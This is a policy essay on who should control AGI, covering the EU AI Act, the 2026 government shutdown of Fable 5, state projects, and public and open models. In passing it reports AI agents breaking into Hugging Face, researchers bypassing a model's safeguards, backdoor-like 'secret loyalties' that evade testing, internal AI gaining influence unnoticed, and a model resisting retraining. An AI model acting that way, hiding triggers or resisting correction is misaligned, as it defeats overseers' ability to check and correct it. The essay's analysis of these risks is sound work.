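The EU AI Act gives regulators more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

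That power is weakest over a model that never reaches the market. The Act's recitals exclude a developer's purely internal use of a model when that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that kept AGI in-house to speed up its research and sold only weaker models might be able to rely on this exclusion, but not if it also sold the AGI model in Europe.

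*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, warns that developers may apply fewer safeguards to the systems they use internally than to their public products. If those systems automated AI research, a misaligned one could gain influence inside the company unnoticed, or the company itself could acquire enormous power out of public view. Most other safeguards begin at release, when customers, journalists and independent researchers can test the model. Stix and colleagues want developers to set rules for who may use internal systems and for what, and to share some information about them with governments.

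The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. In it, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor who could examine internal systems would see far more than a regulator reading summaries, but a company could ignore its auditor's findings or leave the accord without breaking any law. The accord also does nothing for a hospital or a foreign government that a developer's AI has harmed.

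### Could governments act later?

A government that sees no need for strict rules today might plan to impose them once the danger becomes clear. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how it could lose that option. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. His test for whether the option remains is demanding, because it requires that governments still be able to ban training runs above a certain size, find the large clusters of chips, and verify that other countries are doing the same.

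This is feasible now because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most AI chips are in a few large data centres. But better methods reduce the number needed. Estimates cited by Barnett for this improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a model takes 100,000 chips today and everything else stays the same, then after five years at the slow rate it takes

100,000 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 410 chips.

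At the fast rate it would take about 28 chips after only two years. Inspectors would have great difficulty finding a cluster that small.

Stopping a model after training is harder still, because it can run on a few chips and its weights are easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A developer that deleted its model might be unable to prove to another country that no copy remained. Barnett therefore rates developing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

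He considers AI companies' influence over government reversible, but society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse. A new legislature can ignore a company's lobbyists, but if the state relies on a developer's AI, that developer could escape restraint without corrupting anyone.

Barnett's analysis applies less well to one company in one country. A government does not need an international agreement to inspect a domestic developer, and it can seize a data centre without proving to a rival that it has done so. But it has to know what is in the data centre, so the lack of information about internal deployment would hinder even a government willing to use force.

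### Would employees refuse?

Employees can restrain a developer because they see more than regulators do and the company needs their work. In 2018, pressure from Google's staff forced the company out of a military contract. Five years later, OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, but they did so to bring back the chief executive, and they defeated the board. Employees may therefore protect a leader they admire, even if they would restrain one they distrust. Many also own shares in the company, which gives them a financial stake in its success.

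In July 2026, AI company staff tried a gentler method, an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter shows the public and legislators that people inside the companies are concerned, and signing together makes it harder to punish any one of them. But the same executives still make the decision unless the signatories are prepared to stop working.

The threat of a staff walkout will weaken as AI does more of the work. If every researcher at a developer had walked out in 2023, its research would have stopped. A company whose AI could run nearly all of its research might survive a strike for months, and a chief executive who expected resistance could give sensitive projects to AI systems and a few trusted people.

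Automation would also remove employees who might witness abuse. SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees responsible for managing serious safety risks, and the law cannot protect someone the company has already replaced. Even when staff notice a problem, someone with authority has to respond, and at OpenAI nobody did in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

Employees can best restrain a developer while it still needs them. They could use that time to secure protections that would outlast their bargaining power, such as a right to take concerns directly to an outside regulator or a rule that several people must approve any change to a model's loyalties.

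### Could the model refuse?

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused an illegitimate order, developers could train the AI to refuse it instead. Anthropic takes this approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave. The constitution forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and tells it to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts and elections, and whether those involved are acting openly.

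OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is more general. It rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

Rules like these could stop a plotter inside the company from simply ordering the standard model to help. The plotter would have to deceive the model, break the task into harmless-looking parts, or make another version, and each of these takes time and might leave evidence. Publishing the rules also lets customers and critics complain when a model breaks them.

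But a published rule describes what the developer intends, and outsiders cannot see whether it trained the model that way. They can test the public version. Suppose they make 3,000 varied attempts to get help with a coup and the model refuses every time. If it would really help once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − 1/1,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

The tests would give reasonable confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but only for attempts like the ones tested. A model with a secret loyalty triggered by one particular phrase could pass all 3,000 tests, because nobody outside the plot would know the phrase.

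The tests also cover only the version that the outsiders were given. Anthropic says in its constitution that the document covers Claude models for general use and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. OpenAI was running models with reduced safeguards when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep such versions, since they need to find out how dangerous a model is without its refusals. A company head who wanted an obedient model might therefore already have access to one.

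The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. This is a reasonable precaution against a misaligned AI, but it means that even when Claude may refuse an order from Anthropic, it should then accept retraining that would make it comply. A model that resisted retraining might be harder to use in a coup, but it might also be much more dangerous if its judgement were wrong.

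Outsiders would need to work inside the company to check properly whether it follows the rules. According to thezvi, Anthropic intends to go ahead with embedded evaluators even if other companies do not. Such evaluators could examine the training data, test the internal versions and record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights. Because any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, they could then check that the data centre was running the approved version. This would work only if they could inspect every computer large enough to run the model, including those reserved for the chief executive's own projects, and if the company could not send them away when they found something wrong.

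## Would state control be safer?

Some people want the state to control AGI partly because a company can send away evaluators it has invited but cannot lawfully refuse government inspectors. They have very different kinds of control in mind. Under regulation, companies still build and own the models but must all meet legal conditions, such as getting a licence before releasing a model. Emergency powers let officials give one company orders at short notice, often under laws written for another purpose. In a single state-run project, the government develops AGI itself and absorbs or shuts down the private projects.

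A government can move towards ownership in small steps. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts export controls and national-security vetoes as early forms of nationalisation, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. This stretches the word, because a government that blocks a model's release doesn't gain the use of the model. But in June 2026 the American government showed how much control it could take without ownership.

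### How the government shut off Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone that day.

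The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that exposed a few minor, already known flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. If that is right, removing Fable did little to deprive attackers of the ability that had alarmed the government.

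The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in private and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It cited two provisions:

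- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China.
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision clearly supports the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department used a rule about particular countries to exclude foreigners of every nationality. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in America can legally count as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that a competitor can train its own model on Fable's answers. But the same rules don't treat giving a foreigner in America the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though an expert can,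 with effort, reconstruct the original code from it.

Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted existing law covered remote access.

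The dispute ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the government's letter, which also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day.

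By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. The government had therefore gained lasting influence over the company's releases through a temporary order with a doubtful legal basis.

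Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch without being ordered to. Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### What emergency powers leave out

The order left the weights with Anthropic and did not limit how its American employees used the models internally. It would therefore have been a poor defence against a company that wanted to keep AGI for itself. Such a company might not mind losing its customers for a while, and the order would have left it as the only user.

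The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February, might give the government broader powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that a president might use it to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power. If the government's own project took most of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the state would have a near-monopoly without buying any companies. The text of the Act seems to allow this, but lawyers dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

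Most people in this dispute say they would prefer legislation. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. In June there was no public standard, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. The order may still have been an honest response to a frightening report, but without a public standard, outsiders could not tell whether it was motivated by a grudge.

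A licensing law could specify the tests, apply them to every developer and give developers a right of appeal. It could also cover internal deployment, which the June order mostly left out. This would address much of the complaint that companies decide everything alone, without giving the government its own model.

### The case for a government project

A 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a government project seem likely to many people in the industry. According to *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, published in Faster, Please!, he expected Washington to bring the AI companies and large cloud providers into a voluntary consortium once AI approached general intelligence or superintelligence. He thought superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, so the free world's survival would depend on staying ahead of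 China. A company invited to join would know that the government could probably compel it to, so its choice may be less free than the word "voluntary" suggests.

Altman has been sympathetic to state control, even though he would lose control of his company's work. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but he thought this unlikely on the current path.

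The most obvious argument for state control is that voters can remove a government but not the head of OpenAI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a country cannot leave to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. When some readers thought he wanted to rescue the companies' owners, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted their property confiscated. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would wait for the companies to fail before nationalizing them. They want the models to serve democratic values instead of corporate profit. Their plan would be cheaper, but it would not apply to a company whose AGI was making it rich.

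Ackerman's comparison with weapons is persuasive as an argument against private ownership, since few people would want a company to own a nuclear arsenal. It is less persuasive as an argument for nationalisation, because he also fears that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, and security agencies could use a nationalised AGI more easily than one they had to rent.

Another argument for state control is that it could better protect model weights from theft. A RAND study cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help. A state can vet employees and guard buildings. A company can hire guards too, but it lacks a state's intelligence service, which can learn what attackers are planning.

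Supporters of state control can add that the state already has a monopoly on force. A private AGI might create a second armed power that is accountable to nobody, whereas a state has courts, budgets that a legislature must approve, and laws about what soldiers may do. These limits took a long time to develop, and a company would have to create its own.

### What safeguards would a state project need?

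Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts to propose seven safeguards in case a government centralises AGI, which she defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area. She takes no position on whether a government should do so.

| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report at set times, after a set increase in training scale, and whenever a listed dangerous ability appears |
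| Pauses | Staff or leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage requires evidence that it is safe |
| Board | Congress gives technical experts binding power over decisions such as training a new model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | People who do not manage the risks check those who do, and estimate the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for crises, including stolen weights and a power grab inside the project |
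| Verification | Researchers develop ways to check that countries obey an agreement to limit AI |
| Limits on automated research | The board decides what AI systems may do in research and how closely people must supervise them |

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Faster reporting might have helped OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

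Most of these safeguards protect the project's leaders from accidents and poor information more than they protect the public from the leaders. A fast warning about an internal power grab doesn't help if the person who receives it is plotting the power grab, and the division that prepares for one would be part of the project. The board is the main exception because its authority would come from Congress, but its value would depend on whether the president could dismiss its members.

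Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to be able to abandon the race if it cannot make AGI safe. This may be the hardest safeguard to keep, because a government that had spent heavily to beat China would have to tell voters it was stopping.

### Would one project reduce racing?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of one project with several. The paper describes itself as a rough research note and the question as very unclear, but its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good.

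They accept that racing between Western companies can tempt developers to neglect safety, and that a merger would reduce it. But they expect the benefit to be smaller than it first appears. Teams within one project can compete too, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety when rivals examine each other's models or try to look more responsible.

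The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. If America pooled its chips, it might get further ahead and have more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project. The gain from pooling could easily disappear. In an invented example, America starts seven months ahead, gains four months from pooled chips and loses two to bureaucracy, while China gains three from its own merger. America's lead is then 7 + 4 − 2 − 3 = 6 months, one month shorter than before. Even with a longer lead, the government might not pause if it had justified the project as a race.

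*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the logic behind such a race. Supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The first column below gives the paper's version, in points that show only the order in which each country prefers the outcomes. The second subtracts an invented penalty for the extra danger, two points from each country if one races and three if both do.

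| What the countries do | Points if racing adds no danger | Points if racing endangers both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, −2 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

In the first version, racing is always the better choice. With the added danger, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because a payoff of 3 is better than 2. If it expects its rival to race, it should race, because −1 is better than −2. The outcome now depends on what each country believes about the other. This fits the paper's conclusion that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that a country can influence what its opponent does.

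A national project would strongly signal that a country intended to race to build AGI. It might also raise the risk of preventive war, in which a country attacks a rival because it fears the rival will soon use AGI to dominate it. A government could promise not to use AGI to dominate other countries, but its rivals would have less reason to believe it once its army had the model. A state project designed to negotiate and verify limits might send a better signal, though rivals would have to trust inspections they could not fully control.

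### Would the weights be safer?

A single project has fewer security systems to defend and probably more money to defend them. If three companies each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 27%. A single project would be safer if its own chance of theft were below 27%.

A single project's model weights might not stay safer from theft than those of separate companies. Forethought expects the project to attract more serious attacks, and earlier, because its weights would be worth more. If it became very large, it could also have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought therefore thinks merging the companies is more likely to keep weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

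The government could instead provide security to several companies, or require it of them. This considerably weakens the case for state control based on the risk of theft, since a state can lend its expertise without taking over the research. Forethought admits that its authors are not security experts and may be wrong about how well this would work.

### The loss of rivals

Forethought's conclusion depends mainly on concentration of power. With several projects, competitors have the skill and the motive to expose a developer's misconduct, and each has to sell good models to keep its customers. A single project could withhold its best model for longer. Fewer outsiders would be able to find a secret loyalty in its models, and the project would work more closely with the president than any of several companies could.

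A government could write rules to replace these pressures. It might let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought considers such rules weaker than real competition, because the people in charge can reverse a policy, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses business. Forethought has also seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

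The note's authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and would change their minds if they thought the danger was much greater. Someone who put the chance at 50% might accept more concentrated power in exchange for less racing. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the study of AI-enabled coups, commented on a draft of the note, so the two are not independent.

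Forethought disagrees with people who think a merger is bound to happen and the only question is how to do it well. Rising training costs may reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. A government could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model.

Adam Thierer makes a broader liberal objection in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them, while officials who own part of an industry have to choose the winners in advance. He also fears for free speech, and opposes the state taking shares in AI companies as well as owning them outright. Sacks shares the fear about speech. In Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders'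 AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*, he is quoted warning that government AI "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality". But he defended the order against Fable 5.

Thierer's argument is strong while several developers compete, but much weaker if one company owns the only AGI. Like a government, that company would decide which ideas were tried, and it could control what information people see just as effectively.

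### Does an army make the owner safer?

A company head who misuses AGI still has to fear arrest by the government. If the government runs the project, the people who would arrest its leaders work for that same government. Courts, legislators and voters would still be checks on misuse. Soldiers and officials might also refuse an illegal order, but that check weakens as AI replaces them.

Even if a president had better motives than a company head, state control of AGI might be more dangerous because a president also commands an army. Suppose that a company head is twice as likely to attempt an illegitimate seizure of power, but that a president with AGI and an army is ten times as likely to succeed. A successful seizure is then five times as likely under the state project. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ratios.

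An elected government's mandate is also limited. An election gives it power for a few years, but AGI could help it keep that power for much longer, and voters cannot know who will inherit the project. Foreigners have no vote. In June the American government tried to shut every foreign user out of Fable 5, so a European hospital worried about depending on Anthropic would gain little by depending on that government instead. In a dictatorship, citizens would have no say either.

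State control would weaken the commercial motive and give citizens of a democracy more say than they have over a company. But combining AGI with an army and police would increase the worst risk of private control, the lasting seizure of a country. While several developers are close together, a licensing law with inspections looks safer than either a state project or the current ad hoc approach. If one company is already far ahead of all the others, the competition that Forethought worries about losing would already be gone, and an accountable state might be a better owner than an unaccountable company.

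The project would have to answer to people whom the president does not command. Congress could appoint the board and bar the president from dismissing its members without cause. It could also keep the project outside the military chain of command and give congressional experts access to the weights to look for secret loyalties. Forethought suggests limiting a central project to basic training and safety testing, and making it share models nearly as good as its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. The government would then have less exclusive control over what AGI does, and outsiders would have tools good enough to help them notice abuse. Congress would need to set all this up before the project had AGI, while Congress could still cut off the money.

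## Would wider access to the models be safer?

Letting congressional experts examine a government project's weights would be a small step towards wider access. An owner, or a law, could go further and give the strongest models to several bodies outside the owner's control, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and rival agencies. Governments could build public AI, meaning models or computing power that are publicly funded, accountable to the public and widely available. Developers could also publish their weights for anyone to run. People who fear a single owner have long disagreed about how far to go. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that openness divided even the people who worked on AI safety.

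### Giving several bodies the same model

Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any person or small group from having sole access to a powerful model. They think some abilities are too dangerous to make public, but even for these, they write, "it is extremely important that capabilities are not restricted to a single actor". They would decide who gets access to each ability based on what a criminal or a hostile state could do with it.

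| What the AI is very good at | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Many of the developer's employees, and auditors |
| Strategy, persuasion and general office work | The public if possible; otherwise at least the board, employees, auditors, all political parties and trusted foreign governments |

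Strategy is in the last row because strategic advice helps most when nobody else has it. A president with the only superhuman campaign adviser might win every election, but much of that advantage would disappear if the opposition had the same adviser. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the trusted bodies to get the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives.

Sharing of this kind mainly weakens the premise that nothing would reliably stop the owner. An auditor with the developer's best model could search for a secret loyalty with tools as good as the developer's own. But finding one would help only if the auditor could make somebody act on it. The developer would still have its lead over other companies and its reasons to exploit that lead.

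How these bodies get access to the model matters a great deal, because if a court has to use it on the developer's computers, the developer can cut the court off or give it a worse version. Andy Konwinski's July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A developer under investigation would have a much stronger motive to degrade the answers its investigators get.

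The bodies would be safer with the weights on their own computers. They would also need at least one model from a different developer, because a model with a secret loyalty cannot be trusted to look for it. If one company were far ahead, the second model would be much weaker and so much less useful as a check.

Each extra copy of the weights is also another that could be stolen. If ten organisations each held a copy, with an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Sharing a few secure data centres would reduce that risk, provided neither the developer nor the president ran them. Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to partners was a partial version of such sharing, but Anthropic chose the partners.

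### Public computers and public models

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has written two of the main proposals for public AI. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) want the American government to own data centres, train its own models and hire the people to run them. They also want utility-style rules for private companies. Railway companies, for example, once had to stay out of the coal business so that they could not favour their own coal. A similar rule could stop a cloud company from also developing models.

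Their main worry is that a government dependent on one supplier may have to accept its prices, and that the supplier might withhold the product over a political disagreement. They give Musk's control of Starlink as an example. A public system would free the government from "the whims of powerful private citizens". It would help even if the government never sold access, because officials could threaten to do the work themselves.

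A public model would weaken the premise that a lead gives the company power over other people. A government that can run its hospitals and tax office on a public model is much harder for the company to pressure. But the company could still use its own better model however it liked, and a public model reserved for officials would give citizens no access. Such a model could even add to the dangers of state control. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that Congress, courts and the press would watch a public system more closely than they watch Silicon Valley. That is a fair expectation in a healthy democracy, but people living elsewhere need the protection more.

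Governments have already started building public AI in different ways. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, distinguish four approaches:

- **Outsourcing:** the government gets computing power or models from private companies. This is fast, but it can entrench those companies and leave officials dependent on them.
- **Research networks:** the government funds universities and nonprofits, as New York does with Empire AI. Companies have less control, but the networks struggle to match their size and salaries.
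- **State-backed companies:** the government steers the industry through investment funds and firms it owns, as China does. This gives political leaders much more direct control.
- **Public options:** the government builds and runs its own systems alongside private ones.

Only public options and well-funded research networks offer much independence from a private owner of AGI. The people who own a state-backed company may be almost the same people who run the government.

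Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, wants a "research commons" that would give scientists from many institutions large amounts of computing power and access to leading models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute. He thinks that closed laboratories are claiming the right to decide who may work on the most advanced AI, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". He also expects openness to make AI safer, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find mistakes and challenge the experts.

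Konwinski compares the choice to the early internet, where open protocols let people build new businesses without asking a telephone company for permission. The comparison works well for ideas but less well for AGI itself, because anyone could adopt an internet protocol at almost no cost, while a frontier model is expensive to train and run. He concedes that the commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, and hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to methods the companies had overlooked. Even if the commons never built AGI, it could train people who understood the technology and did not work for the developer that owned it, whom auditors and regulators would badly need to hire.

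### How big are the public projects?

Switzerland has produced the most complete public model of the three projects compared here. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and details of the data, so other researchers can study how they made the model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first academic project of its kind at the scale of 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights).

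Training the largest version took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips at a time. Companies and countries have announced data centres with 100,000 chips. With similar chips and equal efficiency, one of those could do the same work in

6,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 60 hours.

These chips can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the arithmetic used for training. Even at that speed, 6 million chip-hours would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold for a frontier model under California's safety law.

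The Swiss team also had to use a machine built for many kinds of science. The team crawled the web on a large scale from the supercomputing centre, partly to check which sites had opted out of AI training, and this once looked like a cyberattack to internet providers. *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report, says the project got its computing through a grant from the centre, so its cost is hard to compare. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the final training run would have cost about $15 million. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, though his figure includes much more than the final run.

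America's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) provides shared access to computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That is $7 million a year, and Anthropic took in the same amount about every 55 minutes at its third-quarter rate. The award pays for coordination, a website and support, so it is a poor measure of the value of the computers.

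According to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, the NSF estimates that all the computers in the network can together perform about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second (3.77 exaFLOPS). If this refers to the arithmetic used in AI, the network is equivalent to about 3,800 of the chips that trained Apertus, or four per team if all the teams worked at once.

California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. Under SB 53, the state's AI safety law, a group of experts is to plan a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but even this work depends on funding from the legislature.

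| Project | What it provides | Known funding | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A finished, fully open model | A grant of computing time | Up to 4,096 chips for about three months |
| NAIRR | Shared resources for researchers | $35 million over five years for the operations centre | Equivalent to perhaps 3,800 chips |
| CalCompute | A plan | None in SB 53 itself | None yet specified |
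| A leading private developer | Frontier models | Billions of dollars per new model | Data centres of up to about 100,000 chips or more |

Another weakness of NAIRR as a check on private owners is that they supply many of its resources. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, including major technology companies. In 2025 Sitaraman and Parek wrote that most of the resources were donations, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors. An AGI owner that no longer wanted independent researchers could stop donating.

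A large country could afford a public data centre if it chose to fund one. If one chip with its share of the building costs $40,000, a centre with 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion. Staying at the frontier would be harder, since Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford tried to take over a government dam project on the Tennessee River. Congress refused, and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which put the region's hydroelectric power under public control. But a public model may fall behind in months, whereas a dam can produce useful electricity for decades. Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, makes a related criticism of Sitaraman and Pascal's paper in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thinks such proposals often rely on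 a view of the industry that is six months out of date.

An older public model could still reduce everyday dependence on the private developer, for example by translating court documents or helping a tax office. But it would not be enough to restrain a company if nobody else had AGI.

### Open weights for everyone

Publishing the weights gives people copies of the model that no owner can take back. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it after a quarrel with the developer, and the developer cannot quietly make that copy worse. In 2015 Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

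If the best model is open, it is much less likely that one developer has a large lead or that such a lead gives it power over customers. But an owner who wanted that power would keep its best weights private, so open models limit that power only if another developer is close behind and publishes its weights. In early 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the frontier, close enough to limit what a closed developer could charge. If one company got three years ahead, everyone else's open models would be about three years behind too. Then only a law forcing the leader to publish its models, including those it used only internally, would make much difference.

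*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) separates the control problem of making an AI do what its designers intend from the political problem of making sure that people who have such an AI use it for the common good. Openness helps with one part of the political problem by making it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits.

Wider access to the models makes the control problem harder because it shrinks the leading developer's advantage over its rivals. Suppose a developer has a working AGI but needs six more months to make it safe. If its rivals have the same methods and are only four months behind, one of them can take the lead while it waits. The leader also can't adopt a safety measure that makes its AI a hundred times slower without losing its lead. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will skip the precautions.

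Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, as some people hope, because systems built from the same open code may share the same flaw. He also points out that having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will protect humans. He does see a benefit in outside scrutiny, since developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about performance. He therefore favours openness about safety methods, goals and plans, even where publishing code would be unwise. His conclusions are tentative, but he thinks the wider political effects of a closer race are negative on balance if the aim is to prevent human extinction.

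Bostrom was writing mainly about sharing code and scientific ideas. A model's weights alone don't reveal everything needed to train a better one, so publishing them probably narrows the gap between developers less than the full openness he discussed. But it does give everyone who has the weights a finished system they could misuse.

### What happens when a release goes wrong?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can still fix mistakes after release. When researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic switched the model off and later added a new filter. Had Anthropic published the weights, neither step would have affected copies people had already downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing, so even an open model that refused nearly every forbidden request in its developer's tests would give little protection.

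The 2026 evidence is more worrying for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards, which is how an attacker would run an open model. OpenAI expects open models to match those agents soon. Delaying a model's release can help, because defenders with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools.

Delay helps less in biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than installing a software update. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to defend against. Suppose an open model would enable 100,000 people to make one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one would is

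1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

These numbers are invented, and it is uncertain how many people lack only the knowledge that AI could give them. Laboratory skill, materials and motive also matter. But the calculation shows why even a very low rate of misuse may be intolerable when many people hold the models and one attack could kill millions.

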